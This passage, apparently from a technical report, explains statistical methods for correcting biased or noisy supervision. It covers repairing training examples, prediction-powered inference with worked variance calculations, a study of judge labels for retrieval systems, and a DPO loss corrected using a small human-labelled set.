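Their alternative uses the same kind of comparisons to repair the examples. It splits the examples in half and trains a model on each half. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the other half, and the supervisor compares them with the existing answers. If she prefers a new answer, it replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15 percent of the dataset per round. The method then trains a new model on the revised examples. This worked better than DPO in all four of their simulated settings.

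Ye and colleagues also tested the method with people, who had one to two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest. Another participant later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Repairing the examples again beat DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. But the results looked most like the simulations with bad examples and good comparisons, so the participants could probably still tell which answer was better.

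The method improves the examples on average if the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. Ye and colleagues expect errors on hard tasks to be systematic, so the condition could fail for some kinds of question even if it holds overall. If the supervisor prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one 60 percent of the time, each such comparison is more likely to keep or introduce the mistake than to remove it.

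### Correcting many cheap labels with a few better ones

A small set of better labels can reveal a shared error that more labels from the same source can't. The main statistical method for this is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the small set to estimate the bias of a large, cheap set, then subtracts that bias.

Suppose a judge model passes 70 percent of 10,000 outputs. Experts label a further 200 outputs drawn at random from the same source. The judge model passes 72 percent of these and the experts pass 60 percent, so the judge model seems to be 12 points too lenient:

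corrected estimate = 70 − (72 − 60) = 58 percent

The estimate is lower than the experts' 60 percent because the judge model passed a slightly higher share of the 200 outputs than of the 10,000. The 200 were probably a little better than average, and the method corrects for this.

The uncertainty has one part from each set:

Var(estimate) = (variance of the judge model's verdicts) / 10,000 + (variance of the difference between judge model and experts) / 200

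The variance of the judge model's verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose that among the 200, the judge model passes 15 percent that the experts fail, and fails 3 percent that they pass. The difference is then +1 for 15 percent of the outputs, −1 for 3 percent and zero for the rest, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.166. This gives

Var(estimate) = 0.21/10,000 + 0.166/200 = 0.00002 + 0.00083 = 0.00085

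The standard error is 2.9 points, and the 95 percent interval is about 52 to 64 percent. Nearly all of the variance comes from the 200 expert labels. Increasing the judge labels from 10,000 to a million would leave the standard error at 2.9 points, but adding 200 expert labels would reduce it to 2.1. A developer who used only the judge model would have reported 70 percent with a standard error of 0.5 points.

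The 200 expert labels alone would give 60 percent with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 10,000 judge labels do help somewhat. If the judge model and the experts disagreed on 30 percent of outputs instead of 18, with the same 12-point bias, the standard error would be 3.8, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge model. A compromise is to use only a fraction λ of the adjustment:

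estimate = 60 + λ × (70 − 72)

With λ = 1 this is the corrected estimate of 58 percent, and with λ = 0 it is the experts' own figure. The best λ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge model's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited judge labels, n expert labels give an estimate at most as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels would give alone. In the original example ρ is 0.63, so adding judge labels to the 200 expert labels can give at most the precision of about 330 expert labels.

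The method corrects an average, not individual labels. The developer learns that the judge model is about 12 points too lenient but not which of the 7,000 outputs it passed are bad. The correction also applies only to outputs like the 200 in the expert sample. Another chatbot, or the same chatbot after training on the judge model's scores, may write in a style that the judge model overrates even more. The developer would need a new expert sample in either case.

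### When thousands of judge labels add little

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, tested how much judge labels add to a small trusted set. They evaluated systems that look up documents before answering a question. Such a system behaves as intended if it answers correctly when it has found the necessary documents and declines to answer when it hasn't. They began with 200 fully labelled cases and added up to 5,000 with labels only from GPT-4o mini. Their Bayesian model estimates the judge model's error rates along with everything else, so it isn't the subtraction described above, but it has the same purpose.

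| Judge labels added | Correct answers: width of 95% interval | Correct answers: average error | Intended behaviour: width of 95% interval | Intended behaviour: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 points | 2.3 points | 9.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 8.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 5,000 | 11.5 points | 2.3 points | 8.0 points | 1.7 points |

With 5,000 judge labels, the intervals became 8 and 15 percent narrower, but the estimates were hardly any closer to the truth. The judge model was very lenient, passing 88 percent of the answers that counted as correct but also 43 percent of those that counted as wrong. About 30 percent of the answers were correct, so ρ is about 0.42, and the 200 trusted labels are worth at most about 240 by the formula n / (1 − ρ²). The interval for correct answers could therefore shrink by 9 percent at best, close to what von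 Däniken and colleagues found.

This result is specific to this judge model, and a more accurate one would add far more. For example, if the experts pass 60 percent of outputs and a judge model agrees with them on 95 percent of the outputs they pass and 95 percent of those they fail, 200 expert labels combined with the judge's labels can be as informative as about 1,000 without the judge.

The judge model may also have been more accurate than it looked. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a stored answer exactly, including capital letters. If the stored answer was "New York City" and the system wrote "New York", the trusted label was "wrong", and a judge model that accepted the answer was counted as making an error. Some of the judge model's apparent leniency may therefore have come from errors in the trusted labels.

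### Training with corrected AI feedback

The same subtraction can be applied to training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, start from the DPO loss on a large set of AI preference labels. They have the AI judge label the smaller human-labelled set as well, measure how far the loss changes there when its labels replace the human ones, and subtract that difference:

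corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels on the small set)

If the answers in the two sets come from different models, the method gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that most resemble those in the large set. Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. One term in the bound depends on the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, divided by the number of human labels. Adding AI labels doesn't reduce this term, just as it hardly affected the standard error of the 58 percent estimate.

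In one test, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40 percent of the preference labels, then restored the correct label for a random 20 percent of the pairs. After ordinary DPO on these labels, the model's reviews were more positive than the starting model's 84 percent of the time. The corrected loss raised this to 93 percent, and training with only correct labels gave 96 percent.

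This is a large improvement, but the errors in the test were randomly flipped labels, which Chowdhury and colleagues' correction also handles without needing trusted labels. The experiment had no systematic errors, such as a judge consistently preferring long, unsound answers to short, sound ones. In theory, the subtraction should remove these errors too, but if only a few of the human-labelled pairs are of this kind, the estimate of the bias on them will be poor. The "human" labels for the film reviews came from a language model, GPT-4o mini.

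### When the experts are wrong too

All of these corrections treat the small set of expert labels as the truth. Suppose the experts wrongly passed 5 percent of the 200 outputs they labeled because they all overlooked the same danger. The correct pass rate is then about 53 percent, but the method moves the judge model's 70 percent to the experts' 58 percent. More expert labels would only narrow the interval around 58 percent.

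Better labels therefore have to come from a source that doesn't share the cause of the error, and credentials alone don't guarantee this. When raters have no settled preference, there may be no better label until the developer decides what to measure. For tasks beyond any available expert, Bowkis and colleagues see two main options, both of which they consider unsolved for the safety research they have in mind. Developers can train models on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or split hard tasks into parts that people can judge.

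Partial observability is easier to deal with. Lang and colleagues mention that researchers could combine a few expensive labels from raters who see everything with many cheap ones from raters who don't. In the CUDA example, an expert could log in to the computer after 200 of the installations and test whether the software runs. This would show how often an installation failed even though its log showed no error. An expert who only read the logs would have to guess, as the raters did.
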